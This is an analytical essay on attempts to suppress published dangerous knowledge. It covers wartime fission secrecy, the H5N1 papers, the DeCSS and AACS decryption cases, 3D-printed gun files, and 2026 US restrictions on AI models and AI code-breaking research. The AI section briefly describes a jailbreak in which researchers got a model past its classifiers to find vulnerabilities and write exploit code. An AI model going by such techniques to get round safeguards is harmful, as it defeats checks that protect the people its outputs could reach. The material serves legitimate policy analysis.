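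One difficulty was deciding whom to trust. Osterholm and another virus expert thought that a small group of researchers already in the WHO's flu network would be enough. Fouchier put the number at well over 100 organisations and perhaps 1,000 experts. A list that long is hard to vet, and anyone on it could forward the file. Breit's readers in 1940 shared an enemy, and most were colleagues who knew one another.

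Nobody had authority over the list either. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said his journal would publish in full by default because no mechanism existed for getting the information to the scientists and health officials who needed it. The US board noted that many of the unsolved problems were legal. If Americans had run the list, they would also have decided what researchers in Asia could read about a virus circulating in their own countries. Developing countries supplied H5N1 samples under a 2011 agreement that depended on their receiving a share of the research's benefits. Francis Collins, director of the US National Institutes of Health, warned the board that withholding the methods might endanger the agreement.

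Enemark proposes that European governments issue permits for "targeted export". A journal would first confirm that the science was sound, then the author would list recipients outside the EU, and the government would license the paper for those people only. The government would also send the findings to every member state of the Biological Weapons Convention, so that nobody could accuse the government of running a secret weapons programme. The scheme might keep the paper from amateurs and badly run laboratories, but it would do nothing against a hostile state, because every government in the treaty would receive the method.

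Any such scheme hurts authors, because scientists build careers on publications. In 1940 Szilard suggested a fund to compensate young physicists who withheld their work, while Breit offered them eventual publication and public acknowledgement. Enemark suggests more secure jobs for flu researchers. Such compensation would probably cost little compared with a pandemic, but it has to reach everyone who might publish, including competitors in other countries. Joliot's refusal was enough to end the 1939 agreement.

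Both episodes also suggest that the chance to contain a result ends well before the paper is printed. Fermi wanted to drop secrecy as soon as the first French note appeared, and Fouchier had told a conference about his result before any security official asked to see the manuscript. The US board concluded that governments should identify such risks early in a project, not when a paper is ready to print. In March 2012, a new US policy required federal agencies to review research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. In October 2014, the White House suspended new grants for experiments that might make flu and two other viruses more dangerous. The suspension could prevent a result from being produced, but only in laboratories that sought government funding.

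## The DVD decryption program that courts banned and the internet copied

The uranium and bird flu schemes dealt with manuscripts that few people had read. DeCSS, a program for unlocking DVD films, was on websites in at least eleven countries before anyone asked a judge to stop it. It is the closest precedent in form for an AI technique. Programmers reduced its method to seven lines of code, anyone with a DVD drive could check that it worked, and people could restate it in prose, pictures or numbers. The main difference is that film studios and a licensing body for the film and technology industries, rather than a government, sought to stop it, and they relied on the courts for enforcement.

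### How the lock worked and who broke it

In 1996 the studios adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS) to stop people from copying DVDs. David Touretzky, a Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist and defence witness, describes it as a chain of keys in *Declaration of David S. Touretzky in Support of Motion for Summary Judgement* (2001). A title key scrambles each film file. The disc holds the title key in scrambled form, and a disk key unscrambles it. The disc also holds 409 copies of the disk key, each scrambled with a different player key. Manufacturers received player keys under licence and promised to keep them secret. Anyone with one player key could unscramble the disk key, then the title key, then the film.

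The designers had planned for a player key to leak. The studios could leave that key off future discs, and any program that relied on it would fail to play them.

In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online reverse-engineered a licensed software DVD player and extracted its key and the decryption method. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001), he was apparently trying to build a DVD player for Linux, a free operating system that had no licensed player. Their decryption program, DeCSS, appeared online on 6 October as an executable, and its source code followed about three weeks later. Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen, but two courts acquitted him in 2003.

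The studios stopped using the leaked key, which made DeCSS useless for new films. By then a programmer named Frank Stevenson had found design flaws in the cipher itself. CSS keys were only 40 bits long, and the flaws let an ordinary computer work out a title key in under a minute without any player key. Newer programs used this attack, so the studios could not stop them by cancelling keys. They would have had to replace the encryption system in every DVD player already sold.

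### Sixty-six letters

The industry's lawyers learned of DeCSS on 25 October 1999. Between 4 and 23 November they sent 66 letters to website operators and internet providers demanding its removal, and about 25 of the sites came down, according to the California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004). On 27 December the DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed CSS, sued in California. It had found at least 118 web pages in 11 American states and 11 countries that had displayed the program or linked to it, and about 93 still did. The association often did not know whom it was suing. Its request for an immediate order listed 72 defendants, but only 21 by name and the rest by web address, as the *Informal DeCSS History Timeline* records.

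Many programmers had been waiting for something like DeCSS. In July, three months before its release, users of the technology news site Slashdot were discussing other code that could decrypt DVDs. One urged people to spread it widely before the lawyers arrived. Another wrote that programmers who have seen an algorithm "don't have a 'forget' button for their brains". When the California case reached court, protesters handed out disks and fliers that supposedly contained the DeCSS code.

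The association's own filings also helped. Openlaw's *DeCSS* notes that the filings listed many of the sites offering the program, and that a declaration by its president included CSS source code. As in the hydrogen bomb case, the people asking for secrecy had put useful information into the court record.

### Why copyright law allowed a ban

Eight studios sued in New York in January 2000 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which forbids offering the public a technology designed mainly to bypass a lock on copyrighted work. Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, was the defendant who fought the case to the end. He had posted DeCSS with an article about it, because leaving it out would have been like "printing a story about a picture and not printing the picture".

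Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered Corley to remove the program. Corley obeyed but kept linking to other sites that had it and urged readers to post more copies. In August 2000 Kaplan made the ban permanent and extended it to links. The US government joined the appeal to defend the statute, and on 28 November 2001 the appeals court upheld the whole order.

The court agreed with *Junger v. Daley* that code is speech, since programmers learn from reading it. But unlike a recipe, which a cook must read and follow, DeCSS could unlock a film with a click for someone who understood nothing about it. The judges therefore distinguished between what the program conveys to a reader and what it makes a computer do, and held that the ban targeted only the second. They compared it to a ban on skeleton keys that happen to have slogans on them. As a result, the studios did not have to meet the strict test from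 the Pentagon Papers case. Instead, the ban had to serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

Links were harder to rule on, because a ban could scare people out of linking to anything. Kaplan had required clear and convincing evidence that the person linking knew the program was on the other site, knew it was unlawful to offer it, and linked in order to spread it. The appeals court found that Corley's links could be banned, but did not decide whether every case needed such a strict test.

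By then the magazine had long since found a way around the ban on links. Soon after Kaplan's ruling in August 2000, it replaced the links with a list of more than 200 unlinked addresses for readers to copy into their browsers, according to Salon's *A bug in the legal code?*. In its 2001 opinion, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit calculated that readers needed four clicks to reach a site from one of these addresses, compared with one from a link.

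The court's separation of speech from function is also harder to maintain than it seems. In a footnote, the judges observed that rudimentary programs could already translate an English description into source code, and predicted that computers would increasingly be able to carry out instructions written for people. Language models now do this routinely. If a page of prose is enough to produce a working program on request, a judge who follows *Corley* must either extend the ban to the prose or accept that banning the code achieves little. Extending the ban would come close to banning the idea, which the court said it was not doing.

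### Why trade secret law did not

On 21 January 2000, the day after Kaplan's first injunction, the trial judge in the California case issued a similar order, barring the defendants from posting DeCSS or the secrets in it. He refused to ban links because that would be "overbroad and extremely burdensome", and he accepted that people in other jurisdictions might ignore the order. Only Andrew Bunner, a part-time Linux user who had posted the program, appealed.

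A California appeals court ruled for Bunner in 2001 on free speech grounds. In August 2003, the Supreme Court of California reversed that decision in *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner*, holding that a judge may forbid someone to publish a trade secret without violating the right to free speech. But the court assumed the information was still secret and told the lower court to check.

The association then tried to drop the case. The appeals court refused because the question was likely to come up again, and in February 2004 it threw out the injunction. The association had no evidence that CSS was still secret when Bunner posted the program or when it asked for the injunction. The judges could think of "no possible justification" for forbidding someone to disclose what was already public knowledge. They also doubted the association had shown that Johansen did anything improper, since California law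 allows people to take a product apart to see how it works.

The California Court of Appeal's ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests. It said that CSS "may have lost" its status as a trade secret, and left the final answer to a trial that never took place. It also recognized that a secret may survive being posted online if the posting is obscure or quickly removed. DeCSS was different because an eager audience had copied it within weeks.

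The New York and California courts reached different results because trade secret law and the DMCA protect different things. A trade secret is valuable because competitors don't have it, so the right ends once they do, even if the first person to publish it acted wrongly. The DMCA protects the encryption on each film, and offering a tool to break it is illegal even if many others already offer one. Kaplan had worried that an injunction would be futile because DeCSS was already all over the internet, but he concluded that this was no defense, just as a man about to set fire to a pasture cannot defend himself by pointing to a wildfire already heading towards it.

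Kaplan also feared that refusing an injunction would reward defendants for getting others to copy the program as fast as possible. The California judges shared that worry but thought trade secret law could not make public information secret again. They considered what people could actually find, much as Floyd Abrams had urged Congress to do after the hydrogen bomb case. Kaplan's answer is reasonable as a rule about who should be held responsible, but it does not make an injunction any better at stopping the program from spreading.

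### Seven lines, a haiku and a prime number

Touretzky posted css-auth, a related decryption program for Linux, on his university web page in December 1999. The following March he opened an online gallery to show how many forms one algorithm could take. It had the source code, a version in a programming language that no computer could yet run, and a line-by-line translation into English. Other people sent in more versions, including a musical setting of the English translation, a picture of the film industry's chief lobbyist with the code hidden in it, and a technically correct description written as a haiku of 456 stanzas.

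Programmers also made the program shorter. In January 2001 two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented a seven-line version, later cut to six, and used it to play part of *The Matrix* for a seminar audience. A graduate of the university wrote another seven-line version in a different programming language.

Phil Carmody, a British computer scientist, turned the code into prime numbers. Every computer file is a string of ones and zeros, so it can be read as one large number. In March 2001 he found a 1,401-digit prime that, written in another base, is a compressed file of the decryption source code without its lookup tables, according to PrimePages' *48565...29443 (1401-digits)*. That September he proved that an 1,811-digit number was prime. According to Carmody and Caldwell's *49310...43537 (1811-digits)* (2001), this number is equivalent to a compiled version of one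 of the seven-line programs, so a computer can run it.

These versions were jokes with a legal purpose. Kaplan's order covered "any computer program, file or device" that could unscramble a DVD and permit copying, and Out-Law asked whether that could include a number. A USENIX slide, *OTHER DeCSS ISSUES*, argues that even the haiku and the T-shirts printed with the code would break the law under the reasoning in *Corley*. The industry did pursue some of these versions, and Slashdot's *If You Can Put It On A T-Shirt, It's Speech* reported that a company selling the shirts had become a defendant. But a judge who banned the haiku would have struggled to explain how the ban was unrelated to the poem's content.

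In September 2001, more than a year after Kaplan's permanent ban, Touretzky searched for the css-auth file by name and got 830 results. The first 20 led to 18 sites, of which nine had the file and eight more linked to copies elsewhere. Of ten sites he checked further down the list, six had it. He found copies in 14 countries. As a defence witness, Touretzky had a motive to find copies, but anyone could repeat the search he described in an afternoon.

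### Publicity caused by suppression

Touretzky's gallery grew because of the lawsuits. His testimony in July 2000 brought newspaper coverage, which led to contributions and then more coverage. By late 2001 he had collected about 60 press clippings. When the film industry demanded the gallery's removal, the *New York Times* wrote about that too, in an article that Tech Insider reposted as *Movie Industry Frowns on Professor's Software Gallery*. People now call this the Streisand effect, after singer Barbra Streisand, whose 2003 lawsuit over an aerial photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

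It is easy to overrate how much legal threats helped spread DeCSS, because people remember the demands that backfired. About 25 websites complied with the letters of November 1999, and those cases drew little attention. DeCSS also had keen users before it had any legal trouble. The lawsuits probably led to more copies and drew in people who had no interest in watching DVDs on Linux, but the program would have been easy to find anyway.

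A second leak, in 2007, is a clearer example. The high-definition successors to the DVD used a stronger system called AACS (Advanced Access Content System). In February a hobbyist published one of its keys, a string of 32 characters, on an internet forum. The key attracted fairly little attention until April, when the body that licensed AACS began demanding that websites remove it. Digg, a popular site where users voted on which news stories to feature, deleted posts containing the key and closed some users' accounts. On 1 May its users submitted and voted for so many stories containing the key that these took over the front page. That night Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, announced that the site would stop deleting them, and put the key in the title of his announcement.

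Digg was an American company with a known address, and such intermediaries usually comply with takedown demands. Digg tried to comply, but its users made that impossible. A key is easier to spread than a technique because nobody has to understand it, but it is also easier to make worthless. The licensing body changed the key for discs released from late May, but hobbyists found the new one before those discs reached the shops.

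### Who obeyed

The orders worked best against businesses. In 2004 a federal judge in California stopped 321 Studios from selling its DVD-copying software, and the company closed a few months later. In 2009 RealNetworks lost a similar case over RealDVD, a program that saved films to a computer's hard drive. The judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, had been the first to rule that source code is speech. RealNetworks gave up the product the next year.

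The DMCA also worried academic researchers. Edward Felten, a computer science professor who had defeated a protection system for digital music, faced a threat of liability if he presented his findings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*. He eventually presented them.

Pages offering DeCSS became less common in the years after the New York ruling, but by then the program was out of date and much of the remaining posting was protest. People who wanted to play a DVD on Linux used newer software. One such player, VLC, began as a student project at the École Centrale Paris, outside the reach of an American injunction, and its source code was free to download. It now has users all over the world and still plays DVDs.

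## Printable gun files and the order to take them down

Film studios and their licensing body brought the main DVD cases, but in May 2013 the US government itself told a publisher, Defense Distributed, to remove files that anyone in the world could already download. The files were gun designs for 3D printers, which build solid objects from a digital model. Defense Distributed is a Texas organisation that promotes access to firearms, and its founder, Cody Wilson, was then a law student. The organisation had been posting designs for gun parts since 2012, and in May 2013 it added the Liberator, a plastic pistol that fires a single shot.

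### The letter of May 2013

The State Department sent its letter on 8 May. According to *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*, Defense Distributed had released the Liberator on 5 May, and the letter covered that design and nine others. The department relied on ITAR, the arms export rules that J. A. Meyer had cited against cryptographers in 1977. Under ITAR, disclosing technical data to a foreigner counted as exporting it, so the department treated posting it on the internet as an export too.

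In its letter, the department said that its rules might cover these files and told the company to take them down while officials decided. The rules set a target of 45 days for an answer, but officials took nearly two years and then refused to exempt most of the files.

Wilson told *Forbes* that people had downloaded the Liberator more than 100,000 times in the first two days, Daily Dot reported. He had reason to want a big number, and many of those people probably had no 3D printer. The United States led the downloads, followed by Spain, Brazil, Germany and the United Kingdom, according to Trusted Reviews' *3D-printed gun hits 100,000 downloads*. Even if the true figure was a tenth of Wilson's, people had downloaded the file more than 10,000 times before the letter came.

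Wilson agreed to clear his own servers, but said that removing the data from public access "might be an impossible standard", according to Smithsonian Magazine. BusinessTech's *Printable 3D gun blueprints hit the web* (2013) reports that he withdrew the files on a Thursday and that they were on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing website, by Friday. The Pirate Bay's operators said that in almost ten years they had never taken anything down because of outside pressure and never would, and the files were still on the site more than three years later.

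### Why the court left the restriction in place

Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and asked for an injunction that would let it publish while the case went on. A trial judge in Texas refused, and on 20 September 2016 the federal Fifth Circuit appeals court upheld the refusal by two votes to one. Writing for the majority in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*, Judge Davis (2016) considered only which side would suffer more from a wrong interim ruling. He did not decide whether gun files are speech or whether posting them is an export.

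The company would lose its rights for a time if the court wrongly left the restriction in place. But if the court wrongly suspended it, the company would post new designs, and foreign websites would copy them and keep them online "essentially forever". The company had argued that restricting files already on The Pirate Bay was absurd. Davis used the same fact against it, because the new files would spread the same way.

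This argument resembles Judge Warren's "disparity of risk" in the hydrogen bomb case, though Davis had firmer evidence because he could point to copies already in circulation. His argument makes sense for designs that nobody had seen, but it gives almost no reason to keep restricting the published ones. Davis came close to admitting this when he wrote that "the bulk of the potential harm has not yet been done". The argument also depends on nobody else publishing comparable designs, and Judge Edith Jones noted in her dissent that designs for printable handguns that fired six or eight shots were already online.

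Jones thought the State Department probably had no authority over the files. To export something ordinarily means to send it to another country, and she doubted that Congress had meant the word to cover an American posting lawful, unclassified information at home. In almost forty years of export controls on munitions, the department had never before enforced them against files on the internet. It could refuse a licence whenever it thought refusal "advisable", and the applicant could not ask a court to review the decision. The department also said the same data could circulate freely in American libraries, in print and at conferences, where foreigners could see it too. It had drawn much the same distinction between Philip Karn's book and his disk.

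The government's best answer was that a gun file, unlike a book, lets someone make a weapon "at the push of a button". Jones replied that users still needed other software, a printer, materials and some skill, so a design file differed from a blueprint only in degree. That description was reasonable in 2016 but becomes less accurate as printers improve.

The full court voted nine to five against rehearing the case, as Davis and Elrod record.

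### From the State Department to the Commerce Department

In a settlement that became public in July 2018, the State Department reversed its position and agreed to let Defense Distributed publish. It had kept the restriction in force for more than five years, and throughout that time anyone could get the original files from The Pirate Bay.

The company briefly put its files back online, but a group of states sued, and on 31 July a judge in Seattle temporarily blocked the settlement. Fortune (2018) reported that gun rights activists began distributing the files from another website. From August to November, Defense Distributed mailed its files to customers on USB drives and memory cards.

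The Trump administration was also planning to move most non-military guns, and the technical data about them, from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's looser export rules. Those rules exclude most published information, so anyone could have freed a gun design from control by posting it online.

The department closed this gap in January 2020 with a rule for gun files on the internet. The rule covers files for making a complete gun, or its frame or receiver, which is the part American law treats as the gun itself. If such a file is ready to go straight into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool, it stays under export control even after it is posted. The rule does not cover printed books or files that still need substantial work.

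In the hydrogen bomb and DVD cases, judges had argued over whether information can remain legally secret after it becomes public. The Commerce Department avoided that question by claiming control over these files whether or not they are secret. An American publisher may therefore need a licence to post a file that has been on foreign servers for years, although the rule does not affect the copies on those servers.

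The states thought the new rules were too weak, and in March 2020 a different federal judge in Seattle blocked the transfer for printable gun files. In April 2021 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision 2–1, because Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the government adds to or removes from the munitions list. The transfer then went ahead. Eight years after the letter, no appeals court had decided whether the First Amendment protects gun files.

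### New Jersey's law and the 2026 ruling

New Jersey acted on its own in July 2018, when its attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed unless it stopped publishing the files for the state's residents. Defense Distributed's lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), write in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that he also urged the company's internet providers to drop it. That November the legislature made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in New Jersey digital instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes the years of procedural manoeuvring before an appeals court considered whether the law restricts speech.

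On 12 February 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled for New Jersey. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, rejected the view that all code is speech. Borrowing an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, she wrote that robbing a bank may be the most instructive way to teach someone how to rob one, but the First Amendment does not protect the robbery. It also does not cover code that merely performs a function. A publisher has to show that the code communicates ideas in the particular use that the law restricts. Judges should consider the kind of code, its purpose, how people use it, what it conveys, and who is communicating with whom.

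The judges found the company's complaint too vague for them to tell whether the First Amendment covered its files. The complaint listed everything from printer-ready models to plain text about gun laws, without explaining which files New Jersey had restricted or what each one communicated. The trial judge had invited the company to add these details, and it had declined. Everytown Law, which litigates for gun control, writes that the decision confirmed that the Constitution lets states restrict files for making guns at home. That overstates the ruling, because another publisher with a better complaint might still win.

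The ruling conflicts with *Junger v. Daley*, in which the Sixth Circuit treated source code as speech first and considered its function second. Blackman and Flores asked the US Supreme Court in August to resolve the conflict. According to the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), New Jersey initially declined to respond, the Court requested a response in September, and the state filed one on 25 November. In early December the Court had not decided whether to take the case.

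A court outside the Third Circuit has already applied its test. On 6 February California sued two organisations, Gatalog Foundation and CTRLPew, for distributing gun files to unlicensed people, according to the California Attorney General's *Ghost Gun Crackdown* (2026). Later that month a federal judge in Florida applied the test in a case CTRLPew had brought against San Francisco's city attorney, and denied CTRLPew the temporary protection it had sought on free speech grounds.

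New Jersey's law has changed what Defense Distributed does. Since 2020 the company has offered its files online again, but it screens visitors and turns away unlicensed people in New Jersey and everyone outside the United States. In 2016 the State Department suggested that the company check its visitors' citizenship, and Jones called the idea "ludicrous" because people can lie online. Screening may still protect the company from prosecution, but a New Jersey resident who is turned away can look for a copy elsewhere.

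### Whether friction stops casual users

People who defend these restrictions can accept that the files won't disappear and still argue that making them harder to find is enough, because a casual user who finds the main website closed may give up before finding a copy. Davis similarly wrote that the world might be full of small arms, but it was not yet full of people able to make untraceable ones "with virtually no technical skill".

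In 2013, though, the takedown made the files only slightly harder to get. They were on The Pirate Bay, one of the best-known file-sharing websites, and readers could learn this from news reports about the takedown. A user also needed a printer, the right materials and some patience, and someone prepared to go to that much trouble would hardly have been stopped by having to search the web. The people who gave up were probably mostly curious, and few of them would have made a gun.

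The argument for takedowns is stronger when printing is easier. In its complaint, California says its staff built a working handgun with code from Gatalog's website "with a few simple keystrokes", according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Sues Florida Company Over ‘Ghost Gun’ Blueprints*. The state has an interest in making this sound easy, but if its account is roughly right, finding a reliable design is now a larger part of the work, and closing a good library of designs might deter more people than the 2013 letter did. A mirror keeps the old files available, but a beginner may also need someone to fix mistakes and answer questions.

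Such libraries have also become harder to close. Wilson complied almost at once because the government knew who he was and violations of the export rules carried up to twenty years in prison. In 2019 other designers formed Deterrence Dispensed, an online collective with no central company that a government could send a letter to. By 2020 it claimed thousands of members, many in places where it is illegal to make a gun without a licence.

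Seizure figures are a poor guide to whether the restrictions reduced use. Counts of "ghost guns", which have no serial numbers, generally combine printed guns with guns that people assemble from commercial kits. A rise might reflect cheaper printers, more kits or better record-keeping, and it is rarely possible to tell from a seized gun where its maker got the file. Neither the Fifth Circuit nor the Third Circuit cited any figures on how many people printed guns before and after a restriction. Blackman and Flores write of "millions of downloads", but that doesn't show how many guns were printed. I don't think this evidence establishes a measured effect either way, so the case for friction rests on plausibility. That case was probably weak in 2013 and may be stronger now.

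Making published material harder to find also does much less to stop determined, well-funded groups. A teenager with a 3D printer may lose interest, but a foreign arms programme or a rival AI laboratory will keep looking, and it needs only one copy.

### Controlling printers and parts instead

Some lawmakers have moved to regulate the printers rather than the files. A New York law could require 3D printers sold for homes and businesses to include technology that blocks them from making guns, according to the Associated Press' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026). The block would work no matter where the user found the file, as long as the printer could detect a gun part and its owner did not disable the check. It would not affect printers that people already own.

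Courts can find restrictions on physical parts unconstitutional too. In March 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a federal rule on ghost gun parts and kits, but it considered only whether the agency had the authority to issue it. In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas held that the same rule violates the right to bear arms and is too vague, according to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026). The Second Amendment would not prevent similar controls on AI chips.

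## What the US government did about AI models and code-breaking research in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to restrict two AI models released three days earlier. Within hours Anthropic, the American company that made them, switched them off for all customers worldwide. That autumn, according to press reports, the NSA asked three AI companies to pause research into breaking encryption, and they did. The government achieved what it wanted far more easily than it had with gun files, mainly because the companies had not yet given anyone a copy of what it wanted to restrict.

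### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It gave Mythos 5, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts.

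The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone.

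The letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions another explanation, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5 and might copy its abilities. That account came from a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter.

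The order took effect so quickly because Anthropic's customers had never possessed the models. They sent requests to Anthropic's own service or to the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The weights stayed on machines that a few American companies controlled, so no customer had a copy to republish. Defense Distributed obeyed the government's letter almost as promptly in 2013, but by then thousands of people had the gun files.

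The order could not withdraw the answers people had already received, though three days of answers was probably a small loss. Its effect was also much broader than its wording, because Americans lost access to the models along with the foreigners it named.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department can privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security writes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the June order the first known use of export controls on a particular advanced AI model.

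Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and its legal basis looked weak. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter covered foreign nationals of every country and didn't specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

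It is also doubtful that the models' users had received an export at all. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer and never sees the weights or the source code. The department had said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

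The department's best reply would be that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to recovering source code from a compiled program, which an engineer can do with a lot of work. The rules still do not treat giving a foreigner the compiled program as a deemed export. This comparison seems persuasive for people who only use the model, but the government would have a stronger case for employees with direct access to the weights.

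The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the published exclusion, which exempts material that is already public. That argument looks weaker, because the hundreds of millions of people who could use Fable 5 could not download it.

Members of Congress asked about the new use of the law in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and a week later the department withdrew the challenged controls. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

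### Anthropic's objections and the return of the models

Anthropic obeyed but called the order a misunderstanding. It said that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, almost no new model in the industry could be released. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set by statute.

Anthropic also tested whether the order had kept anything dangerous from anyone. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in the Amazon report. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but anyone could check it because the other models were available. If the result is right, a foreign hacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have used Kimi to do everything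 in the Amazon report.

Hoefer sees two theories of control behind this dispute. Under the first, a government restricts a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do. Under the second, a sensitive ability is reason enough to restrict a model, whatever else is available. The second is easier to administer, and its defenders say that a government that waits for proof may act too late, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. That argument is strong for weights that a company is about to release, but weaker for a model that runs on the company's own servers, because the company can switch it off at any time.

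The government restored access in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" and foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing and research.

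None of the changes Anthropic announced involved checking anyone's nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what the company had done about access by foreign nationals, which was the order's only formal concern. The order may have mattered most as leverage, since it ended with commitments that went well beyond the original complaint.

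In the same month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of approved customers at the government's request. Officials seem to have relied on requests for the code-breaking research too.

### What the companies and officials say about the cryptography findings

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that each company's researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had recently discovered flaws in some of the encryption methods the internet relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics, not the software, so the algorithms must be replaced. Both companies say they reported the findings promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from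 helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The statement does not mention a pause in research.

The government had already issued a public warning on 2 December, when the NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the passage that caused the alarm, which said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use and that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. The NSA and two other federal bodies added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery and said the threat was not immediate.

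On the same day, eight large technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and the two laboratories, endorsed the call to upgrade. The joint statement does not name the affected systems. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, who had been briefed. He told organisations to assume the affected systems include "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". Elliptic curve cryptography is another common kind of public-key encryption, and the two methods protect web traffic, online banking and card payments.

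These findings, which Anthropic withheld, are easy to confuse with another set that it published on 30 November. The published papers, also produced by AI, concern lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Otto's report linked the NSA's warning to the lattice papers. The companies say that the two sets of findings are unrelated, that the government was referring to the withheld ones, and that these do not affect the new standards. The published attack would need a quantum computer vastly larger than any that exists, whereas somebody might already be able to use the withheld findings.

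### What unnamed sources say

Everything known about the pauses comes from anonymous sources. According to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), The Information first reported that OpenAI had kept its AI from working on code-breaking mathematics, and the *New York Times* then reported that the NSA had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to pause.

Axios published *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* on 6 December, and interstice (2026) reposted it on the forum LessWrong. According to Axios, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling officials since the summer that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This is compatible with the joint statement, because a weakness can greatly reduce the computing power an attack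 needs and still leave the attack impractical. The administration asked for a pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. Axios could not tell whether every company had agreed. It also reported that the administration had secretly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models.

Reuters went further the same day, reporting that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. It cited two people in the report, which Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One source said Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October and Google's work had more or less stopped in November.

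The sources also described rules that the NSA was considering and had shown to the companies. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The NSA would see any significant code-breaking result first, and companies would have to limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The NSA, Google and Anthropic did not respond to questions from Reuters, and OpenAI referred the news agency to the joint statement.

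### Whether the government should decide

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role in a podcast that aired on 6 December. He called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government has a strong interest in it, and said officials were right to decide who sees which findings and when. His argument is about who has the authority to decide, so someone could accept it and still think a pause was a mistake.

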